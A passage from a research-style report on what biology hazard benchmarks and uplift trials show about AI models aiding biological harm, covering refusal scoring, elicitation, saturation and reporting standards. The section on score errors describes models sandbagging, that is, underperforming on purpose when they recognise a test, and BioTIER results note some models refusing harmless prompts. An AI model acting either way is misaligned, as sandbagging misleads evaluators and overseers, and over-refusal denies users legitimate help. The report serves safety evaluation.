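Most of the model's answers were right, but fewer than half were complete enough to pass even the cautious threshold, and experts saw little danger in most of the answers. The team judged the overall risk to be relatively low, though a benchmark that scored only accuracy would have made the model look alarming. These results are direct evidence that the share of correct answers on a hazardous subject can greatly overstate the share that would help someone do harm.

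The low percentages are not entirely reassuring. Ten per cent of 942 is still about 94 answers, and a person stuck on one problem needs only one good answer to it. The ratings are also opinions based on the text alone, since nobody tested whether the answers would work. The framework allows for different users, but the pilot's published results are broken down only by threat category and by why each question was hard to answer with a search. Without a breakdown by user skill, it is unclear whether the hazardous answers would have helped beginners or only people who already knew a good deal.

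### Grading competence and grading risk

BioTIER, another SecureBio benchmark, also sorts its items into levels, but by risk. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write 542 prompts and divided them into three sets according to who should get an answer. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts whoever is asking. It should refuse another 149 when the general public asks, although verified researchers may need the answers, and it should always answer the remaining 144. The last set includes some harmless prompts that come close to a dangerous subject, to catch models that refuse anything that sounds alarming.

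Each prompt in this scheme has separate labels for its risk set and for the technical sophistication of the person who might have sent it, so a dangerous prompt can come from a beginner and a harmless one from an expert. The graders check only whether a model provides the substance of what the user wanted, not whether the answer is correct, so a model that confidently gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question fails just as it would for a right answer.

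Like the refusal questions in SciKnowEval, BioTIER therefore does not measure how much biology a model knows. The 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts they should have refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it answered only 76.3% of harmless prompts, whereas most models answered more than 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge and refusal scores differed widely. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it outscored every human expert on four tests of biological knowledge. After its release, it refused only 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones.

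Refusal scores can also change much faster than competence. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of correct refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points, Grok 4.20's fell by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed. Gemini's improvement came with a sharp rise in refusals by Google's external filters, which suggests that Google had strengthened its safeguards rather than that the model's knowledge of biology had changed.

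When a model refuses questions on a test of competence, its score can reflect both its ability and its willingness to answer. OpenAI has a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting, on which the experts' most common answers are right 80% of the time. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%, and refused or avoided another 16. Its score would be 90% if those 16 counted as successes, or 86% (38 of 44) if they were left out. The model can therefore place well below the experts or clearly above them, depending on how refusals are counted.

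OpenAI reports the higher, adjusted score alongside the raw one as a cautious upper limit. This is sensible for a developer that wants to avoid underestimating a model, but it can make a model that refuses more often look more capable. OpenAI attributes some of the large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's adjusted scores mostly to its safety training. A forecaster who plotted only the adjusted scores might mistake more frequent refusals for a growing ability to do harm, but using only the raw scores could hide real progress. Testing a version of the model without trained refusals avoids the problem, though outsiders rarely have access to one.

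## What a low score and a high score each establish

Refusals are only one reason a model's score can differ from its ability. Whether the difference matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. A developer who treats a low score as permission to release a model has to be sure that the score doesn't understate the model's ability, and anyone who treats a high score as a sign of danger has to rule out an overstatement.

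### Rule-out and rule-in evidence

Rule-out evidence shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and rule-in evidence shows that it has one. Benchmarks are usually better at providing rule-out evidence, because their questions are easier than the real task. A model with a low score is therefore unlikely to manage the real task, but a model with a high score may still be unable to do it.

Ho and Berg take a low score on a biology benchmark as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous". SecureBio also counts ruling out abilities among the main uses of benchmarks, as long as the testers elicited the model's best work.

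Some invented figures show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give dangerous help. A model that could do so would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after a pass is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

After a fail, the same calculation gives a probability of hazardous capability of about 3%. A fail therefore removes most of the initial probability, while a pass raises it by only eight percentage points.

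A low score is reassuring only if an attacker would need the ability the test measures. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) warns that experts can choose the wrong ability to test. A model that is bad at thinking up new threats might still help an attacker in ways nobody checked. Two models that each fail alone could also succeed together if one has good ideas and the other is good at working out details.

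The Forum suggests expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a beginner using a model still does far worse than an expert on key technical tasks, the model has probably not removed the technical obstacle. But leading models now outscore experts on most hazard benchmarks, so comparing their scores with experts' scores can no longer rule out risk.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes how sceptics discount high scores. When a model passes a knowledge test, they reply that knowledge isn't practical skill. When it passes a troubleshooting test, they reply that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. Developers keep building harder tests, but each one reassures them only until a model passes it. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak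 to justify costly action. Righetti proposes agreeing in advance on tests so hard and realistic that a pass would clearly justify such action.

On a harder test, a pass would be more informative than a fail. If 60% of dangerous models would pass but only 2% of harmless ones, a pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 88%. A fail would lower it only to 9%, compared with 3% for the easier test. Developers therefore need hard tests to identify dangerous models as well as easy ones to rule danger out.

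### Errors that lower or raise a score

Errors that make scores too low mainly weaken a low score as evidence that a model is not dangerous, and errors that make scores too high mainly weaken a high score as evidence that it is. The table extends the invented example, again starting from a 20% chance of danger.

| State of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
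|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properly run | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| Weak elicitation | 65% | 40% | 13% | 29% |
| Leaked answers | 98% | 85% | 3% | 22% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |

If testers do a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities, the risk remaining after a fail is four times what it would be on a properly run test, while a pass means about the same. If the answers have leaked, a pass is almost no evidence of capability. A fail is still as reassuring as it would be without the leak, because the model failed even with help.

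Weak elicitation makes scores too low. Righetti points out that the human experts in FutureHouse's original LAB-Bench study could use tools but the models could not, so the models might have done much better with a web search. In software security, scores on one kind of test rose from 2% to 71% when a Google team replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo and gave it better tools. The newer model explains part of that gain, but treating the first score as lasting reassurance would still have been a serious mistake.

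The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort that a realistic attacker would make and to leave a margin, because prompts and tools improve after a model's release. The strongest version to test isn't always the one trained to refuse less. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them, possibly because the extra training to reduce refusals had damaged its performance.

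Leaked questions can raise a model's score even if it never memorises the answers. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a study in which training on a benchmark's practice questions doubled models' scores on that benchmark and sometimes lowered their scores on others. To detect leaks, SecureBio keeps some tasks within the organisation and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. It also adds distinctive strings of text to its tests so it can search for copies.

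Clues in the question format usually raise scores too, since a model may spot the right option without knowing the subject. An easy format can also hide progress between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, but when they had to select every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

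Faulty questions mostly hold down the scores of strong models. If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 90%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found signs of saturation on several public biology benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues report that scores on these levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions. Strict marking can also lower scores, such as by rejecting a correct answer in different units, while lenient marking gives credit for guesses. An expert baseline that is too low, as ABC-Bench's probably is, makes a model look more dangerous by comparison.

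Developers' incentives can push scores either way. A high score on a general science benchmark is good publicity, so developers have a reason to train for it, but a high score on a hazard benchmark may require them to add safeguards or delay a release. Ho and Berg therefore see an incentive to test or report too little, and SecureBio thinks a company could suppress its model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability kept growing. Benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, which people use both to advertise usefulness and to check for danger, are subject to both pressures.

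Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test and deliberately underperform, which AI researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio considers this an increasingly relevant problem that nobody has conclusively solved. It is especially serious when a low score is used to rule out hazardous capability, because more capable models may be better at sandbagging, so their scores could understate their ability the most.

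### Saturation

A model can beat the experts on a benchmark without saturating it. In 2025, Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%.

A saturated benchmark can't reassure anyone about a new leading model, because that model will almost certainly pass. A pass isn't much of a warning either, because harmless models pass too. In the invented example, a pass on the saturated test raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 21%. A fail lowers it to 5%, so the test can still help to clear weaker models. A small developer could therefore use an old benchmark to show that its model is well behind the leaders.

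Saturation can also affect only part of a benchmark. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks, and a pooled score can hide such gains.

SecureBio responds to worries about saturation by arguing that most benchmarks last for a few generations of models, so testers can introduce a harder one before the old one saturates. If testers run several models on both benchmarks, they can use the results to link the two sets of scores and keep a continuous record of progress. SecureBio's public dashboard has the kind of data this requires.

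Overlap between the old and new tests works well for showing which models are ahead and whether they are still improving. It is less useful for converting scores from one test to the other, because models don't all respond to a harder test in the same way. When FutureHouse replaced LAB-Bench, for example, some models lost much more accuracy than others. A danger threshold doesn't carry over automatically either. If experts have agreed that scores below 60% on the old test are reassuring, they still have to work out what score is reassuring on the new one. SecureBio acknowledges the related problem that researchers have less time to validate each benchmark before they retire it.

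### False reassurance and false alarms

Wrongly concluding that a model is safe could contribute to a biological attack, which would be far worse than a developer restricting a harmless model after a false alarm. SecureBio calls this a "catastrophic asymmetry".

A simple rule shows how the costs affect the decision. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger and A the cost of an unnecessary precaution. If the precaution would prevent the harm, it is worth taking when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, or

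p > A / (A + M)

If missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as taking the precaution, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. In the invented example, a fail on a properly run test lowers the chance to 3%, so the developer could do without the precaution, but a fail with weak elicitation leaves it at 13%, which is high enough to justify the precaution. The same low score can therefore justify different decisions, depending on how well the testers did their work.

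The right response to an uncertain score also depends on how much harm each precaution would do. Further testing does little harm compared with missing a danger, so the Frontier Model Forum says developers may prefer to test too many models in depth rather than too few. Withholding a model or pausing development does much more harm. Righetti stresses that such measures need stronger evidence because they would hurt the company and everyone who would have benefited from the model.

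Testers often report uncertainty by saying what they can't rule out. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab was "unable to rule out" that most of the models it had tested belonged in the middle of its three risk zones for biology and chemistry, but said that any further claim would need more detailed study. Ho and Berg saw no strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the possibility was hard to rule out. Reading either conclusion as proof that a model is dangerous would overstate it.

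### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the testers produced it. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for the documents that developers release with new models. They had consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, and its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

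| Category | Criteria | Main information to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The danger in question, any scores that would rule an ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, and how people or models marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, its active safeguards, and the prompts and tools |
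| Model's performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they did, or the reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusions, what would have changed them, near-term predictions, time for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so they don't all apply to every test. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's makers have published it elsewhere.

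A high score under STREAM doesn't guarantee that the test is good or the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report could meet the standard even if its tests and conclusions were badly flawed, as long as it gave readers enough information to find the flaws.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. One or more reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they summarised, but none met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of what results would have changed its conclusions. Without that description, readers can't tell whether a developer would have accepted any score as evidence of danger.

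Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert baselines from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Still, the baselines suggested roughly expert performance or better, while the original comparison had shown only steady improvement.

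Poor reporting is common outside biology too. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* collects published results from many kinds of benchmark and reports that 78% of them omit at least one detail of the test set-up.

### Private questions and outside scrutiny

The most informative hazard benchmarks are often the hardest to publish. Questions that closely match a real threat could help an attacker, and any published question may end up in a model's training data. But if the questions are kept private, outsiders can't check the answers.

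Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the questions required recalling facts or reasoning and planning, so readers could not know which level of ability the score reflected. The score is also imprecise because the test is so short. A model that would get 60% of such questions right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 43% to 77% on 33 of them.

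Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with the sensitive parts removed. If details are too sensitive to publish at all, STREAM lets a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Ho and Berg doubt that safety explains all the secrecy, since developers also leave out harmless details. In one of Anthropic's trials, the threshold for concern was five times a baseline score of 25%, which would be 125%, but the report did not give the range of possible scores.

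The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three degrees of disclosure. Developers would normally publish their general methods, main results and the limitations of their tests. They would share detailed threat descriptions only with trusted experts, and restrict specific weaknesses and private question sets to those who need them. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish the details of elicitation. Many wanted them to, but others worried that the details would help people misuse models.

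Some of those experts also wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability. There are two good reasons for this. A hidden flaw in such a claim could lead to false reassurance, which is worse than a false alarm. Describing a test that a model failed should also reveal less about how to misuse the model than describing one it passed.

SecureBio, which tests models for several developers before release, tries to protect its questions without letting developers control its findings. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its public reports, but not unfavourable results, and it states whether any removal affects its conclusions. It doesn't give them the answers to its private tests or let them train on any part of its evaluations. Readers still have to trust SecureBio's account of questions they can't see. The quality of its tests also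 depends on its access to the model, and it promises to say in its report if that access was too limited to judge an ability properly.

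## Whether models that score well help people in the laboratory

Even a trustworthy score measures only how well a model works by itself. It implies danger only if a person can ask the model for help, recognise a good answer and carry it out, which is the fourth premise of the argument. Two trials published in February 2026 tested this premise with beginners, using largely the same 2025 models. The models more than tripled beginners' accuracy in tests on a computer, but made no clear difference to how many people finished the work in a laboratory.

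### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the laboratory trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and part of LAB-Bench, so the trial directly tests whether high-scoring models help people.

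Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to request. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial's main outcome, chosen before it began, was the completion of three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The main outcome therefore gives no evidence that models helped people finish.

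Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

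The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

### What nine successes can show

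Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead of the other group. Active Site says that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The team had expected far more people to finish. It planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from the 6.6% observed in the internet group to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would require more than 300 people in each group.

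The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models more than doubling it. The trial is good evidence against the very large benefit the team planned to detect, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The team later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the team chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

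A real project would also be harder than the trial. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from outside, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one project, so even a much higher completion rate would not have shown that a beginner could carry out a real project alone.

### The computer-based trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks. Most did one task under one of these two conditions. Participants had up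 to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The headline result is that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Beginners with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline.

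Models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and beginners using them scored 42.2%. On a test of molecular biology, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Much of the models' ability therefore didn't carry over to the beginners' results, even though the beginners only had to submit an answer.

Some of the loss probably came from misplaced caution. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But deferring is a good strategy only when the model is right more often than the user, and a beginner can't easily tell when that is.

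The two groups were small, and some participants had tested language models before. A more basic limitation is that the trial measured success by benchmark scores. It shows that a model that does well on a test can help a beginner do well on the same test, which supports part of the fourth premise. But it can't show how closely the test relates to laboratory work, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question.

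### How both results can hold

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the trials, because a 3.5-fold gain is above the whole range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Poor manual skill makes success rarer in both groups, but it doesn't by itself shrink the ratio between their success rates. Suppose a beginner who wants to make a wedding cake has a 20% chance of finding a workable recipe and, separately, a 30% chance of baking and icing the cake properly. The chance of a good cake is 6%. An assistant that triples the chance of finding a workable recipe, to 60%, also triples the chance of a good cake, to 18%, even if the beginner gets no better at baking or icing. For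 the ratio to have been smaller in the laboratory trial than in the computer-based one, the models' advantage in finding the right information must have been smaller there too.

One likely reason is that the internet was more useful for the laboratory tasks than for the Virology Capabilities Test. Web searches are little help with the test by design, so beginners with only the internet did very badly on it. The laboratory tasks were standard techniques with plenty of guides online, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so the models could not have doubled that rate, let alone quadrupled it.

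One result from the computer-based trial fits this explanation. In one of its eight task sets, every participant received the most important research paper. People with models scored 53% on that set and people without them scored 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the set, which makes the comparison less reliable, but models would probably add less when people already have good written guidance.

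Beginners in the laboratory also had to describe their problems to the model, whereas benchmark questions are written by experts who use the right terms and include the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not notice the detail that matters, or may not know that it matters. A photograph can show things that a beginner would not think to mention, but Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. But neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells.

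Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

An experienced user might get much more from the same model than a beginner would. When Reilly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a hint about where to look helped it. A trained biologist could often supply that kind of hint, but a beginner usually could not. Neither trial tested trained biologists, so both may understate how much models help people who already have some skill.

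### Where the participants with models went wrong

The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the laboratory trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It uses participants' notebooks and their conversations with models to find where people failed at assembling DNA, the one task on which the group with models did worse. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

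| Stage of the task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work. But many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 31 people made choices that could not have worked, and only 17 failed after making workable ones. The success rate among people who made workable choices was therefore 41% instead of 21%.

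Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet.

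This projection is optimistic, because the people who chose well were probably also better at lab work. The counts also cover only the group with models, so they do not show how often the internet group made the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, which suggests that the models' advice was about as good as a web search.

Even so, the reanalysis showed that part of the gap between the models' high scores and the trial's poor results came from a digital task that the models did badly, and that a benchmark could have tested directly. Changing a benchmark's questions is easier than fixing a problem that no written test can detect.

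### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as knowing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. Some people took the laboratory trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing harm, since models mostly offer words. Others thought it showed only that models from mid-2025 were weak.

The case for a lasting barrier is largely historical. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet production site that took five years to produce a weapon, even though the institute that designed it had sent detailed instructions and samples. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and they needed years of testing to adapt the process to local conditions. If trained staff with detailed instructions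 and state support struggled this much, better instructions from a model would probably not be enough for a beginner.

Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that some know-how is spread across a team, so no member has all of it and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. A covert group would struggle to build such knowledge because secrecy hinders learning. Beginners also can't tell when AI advice is wrong.

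In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone skilled and failing repeatedly under supervision. Her example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors and microbiologists, whose attempt at a biological attack harmed nobody. She worries that tests of written knowledge will mismeasure the danger now and give no warning if AI tools begin to acquire practical skill.

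Developers do test for tacit knowledge, but in a form that critics consider too narrow. OpenAI, for example, uses a private set of multiple-choice questions about practical know-how. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), only people who work in the field or have tried the procedure should know the answers. Every model tested outscored a strong individual expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts have redefined the term to mean tips that someone could write down. Multiple-choice questions can test only such tips, so a high score is little evidence that a model has other tacit knowledge.

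In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue that people treat very different laboratory skills as a single obstacle. They sort these skills by how long each takes to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They accept that the expert judgement needed for undocumented failures is a real barrier for beginners, but argue that the simplest routes to harm do not require it. Basic laboratory skills are widespread, and American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

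Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that language models can put into words what a technical project needs to succeed. They held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate. They believe that assessments create a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as reassurance. However, their evidence consists of text, and the laboratory trial shows that a person with helpful text can still be far from a finished result.

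The trial gives each side some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult for beginners because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the people with only the internet succeeded within eight weeks. This is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic techniques quickly. The success rates below 20% on the other two core tasks are weaker evidence for the barrier than they seem, because the reanalysis shows that bad planning caused many of the failures in one of them.

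A survey taken before the results came out offers some evidence for the barrier. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main outcome. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists knew the work best but overestimated the beginners most, with medians of 30% and 40%. That is a small sample, but people who have mastered a skill may no longer notice how much they had to learn, which is close to Ouagrham-Gormley's point that some know-how is unconscious.

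Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different projects in mind. Ouagrham-Gormley is thinking of a whole weapons programme, from the first design to a usable weapon, and the trial tested nothing comparable. Jia and colleagues are thinking of one person taking the easiest route. Models could remove most of the obstacles on that route and still be of little use to a programme that depends on many people working together. A forecaster who cites tacit knowledge as a barrier therefore has to say which project it is supposed to prevent.

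The argument that beginners can't check a model's advice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. That limitation mattered a great deal in 2025, since many participants were still using the wrong materials in their last attempt. As models make fewer mistakes, a beginner who follows them blindly will go wrong less often.

### How SecureBio ranks the evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are the weakest, followed by tests of a model by itself, including benchmarks, and then uplift trials in real laboratories. The strongest evidence would be an actual attack or near miss involving AI, but even that might be inconclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model. SecureBio does not give demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a model, their own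 tier because it thinks they should illustrate better evidence rather than replace it.

By SecureBio's standards, only Active Site's trial has so far been large enough to qualify for the third tier. Even a higher-ranked trial can miss a real effect if it has the wrong participants, too little time or tasks of the wrong difficulty, and readers may then take its result as proof of safety. Ranking trials above benchmarks is reasonable when both are well designed, but a good benchmark can be more informative than a trial too small to detect the effect being studied.

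AI is particularly hard to study in trials because both the models and their users keep changing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. One complained that readers confuse how well people use a model today with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. Trials measure current use, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people would use it with that practice.

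Interviewees also described models that change in the middle of a study and comparison groups that gain access to AI anyway. Both problems arose to a small extent in Active Site's trial. New models came out in roughly the trial's last two weeks, and the group with models gained access to them. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding those people did not change the conclusions.

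METR (2026), which tests AI models and helped run the trial, suspects that trials may understate what models can do in the world, because participants have only weeks to learn to use them and outsiders may later build better tools around them. It adds that the trial addressed only one danger, a beginner doing laboratory work. Testing whether models help teams of experts design something new would be much harder, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

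### Benchmarks as stand-ins for trials

If trials are too slow to repeat for every model, developers need a faster measure that predicts trial results. Vaccine researchers can often use an easily measured immune response to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. SecureBio proposes to look for "correlates of uplift" in the same way.

Researchers would first record in detail how people in a trial used their models. They would then identify where a model's advice led to success or failure, and find or write benchmark questions about those points. Suppose one model's advice helped participants avoid a common mistake and another's did not. If the first model also scored higher on questions about that mistake, the questions might predict how useful later models would be. Developers could then test each new model on these questions before release.

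The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND comes close to a first attempt to find out whether models that score well help people in the laboratory. It identified mistakes that hurt participants and found that newer models avoid several of them. It lacks evidence that better advice would have changed the outcome, a gap that a reader had already pointed out in a comment on SecureBio's proposal. Participants given the right advice might have ignored it or failed at the next step, and only another trial can show how often that happens.

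A second difficulty is the number of trials. One trial gives a single data point, which cannot show a trend. Even three or four trials over several years would prove little, because nearly all benchmark scores rise over time, and if uplift rose too, it would appear to correlate with all of them. A more convincing test would be to give people in the same trial different models and see whether the benchmark ranks the models by how much they help. METR says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But splitting them into more groups makes each group smaller, and Active Site's groups were already too small to detect a moderate effect.

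A benchmark that predicts uplift for undergraduates in 2026 might not predict it for trained biologists, or for undergraduates who have used AI for years. Benchmark scores can also be gamed, unlike the immune responses that vaccine researchers measure. Developers that know which questions matter could train their models to do well or badly on them, and the scores would then stop tracking the underlying ability.

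Another reader suggested a compromise between benchmarks and full trials. Experts would work through a realistic scenario with or without a model and produce a written plan, which a trusted practitioner would try in a laboratory. This would test how people and models work together, and would cost less than having every participant do the laboratory work. It would provide little evidence about beginners' hands-on skills, though the reanalysis suggests that planning was at least as large a problem in the one task it examined. Some developers already run smaller studies of written plans.

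Cost may be a smaller obstacle to full trials than SecureBio suggests. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but this saves less money if models outscore the experts within months and someone has to build a harder test. METR considers skilled staff the main shortage, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

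METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict practical help, and using benchmarks to assess models released between trials. Four new leading models came out during the 2025 trial, so even this schedule would leave some models without a trial of their own. METR accepts such gaps only where a developer can strengthen its safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

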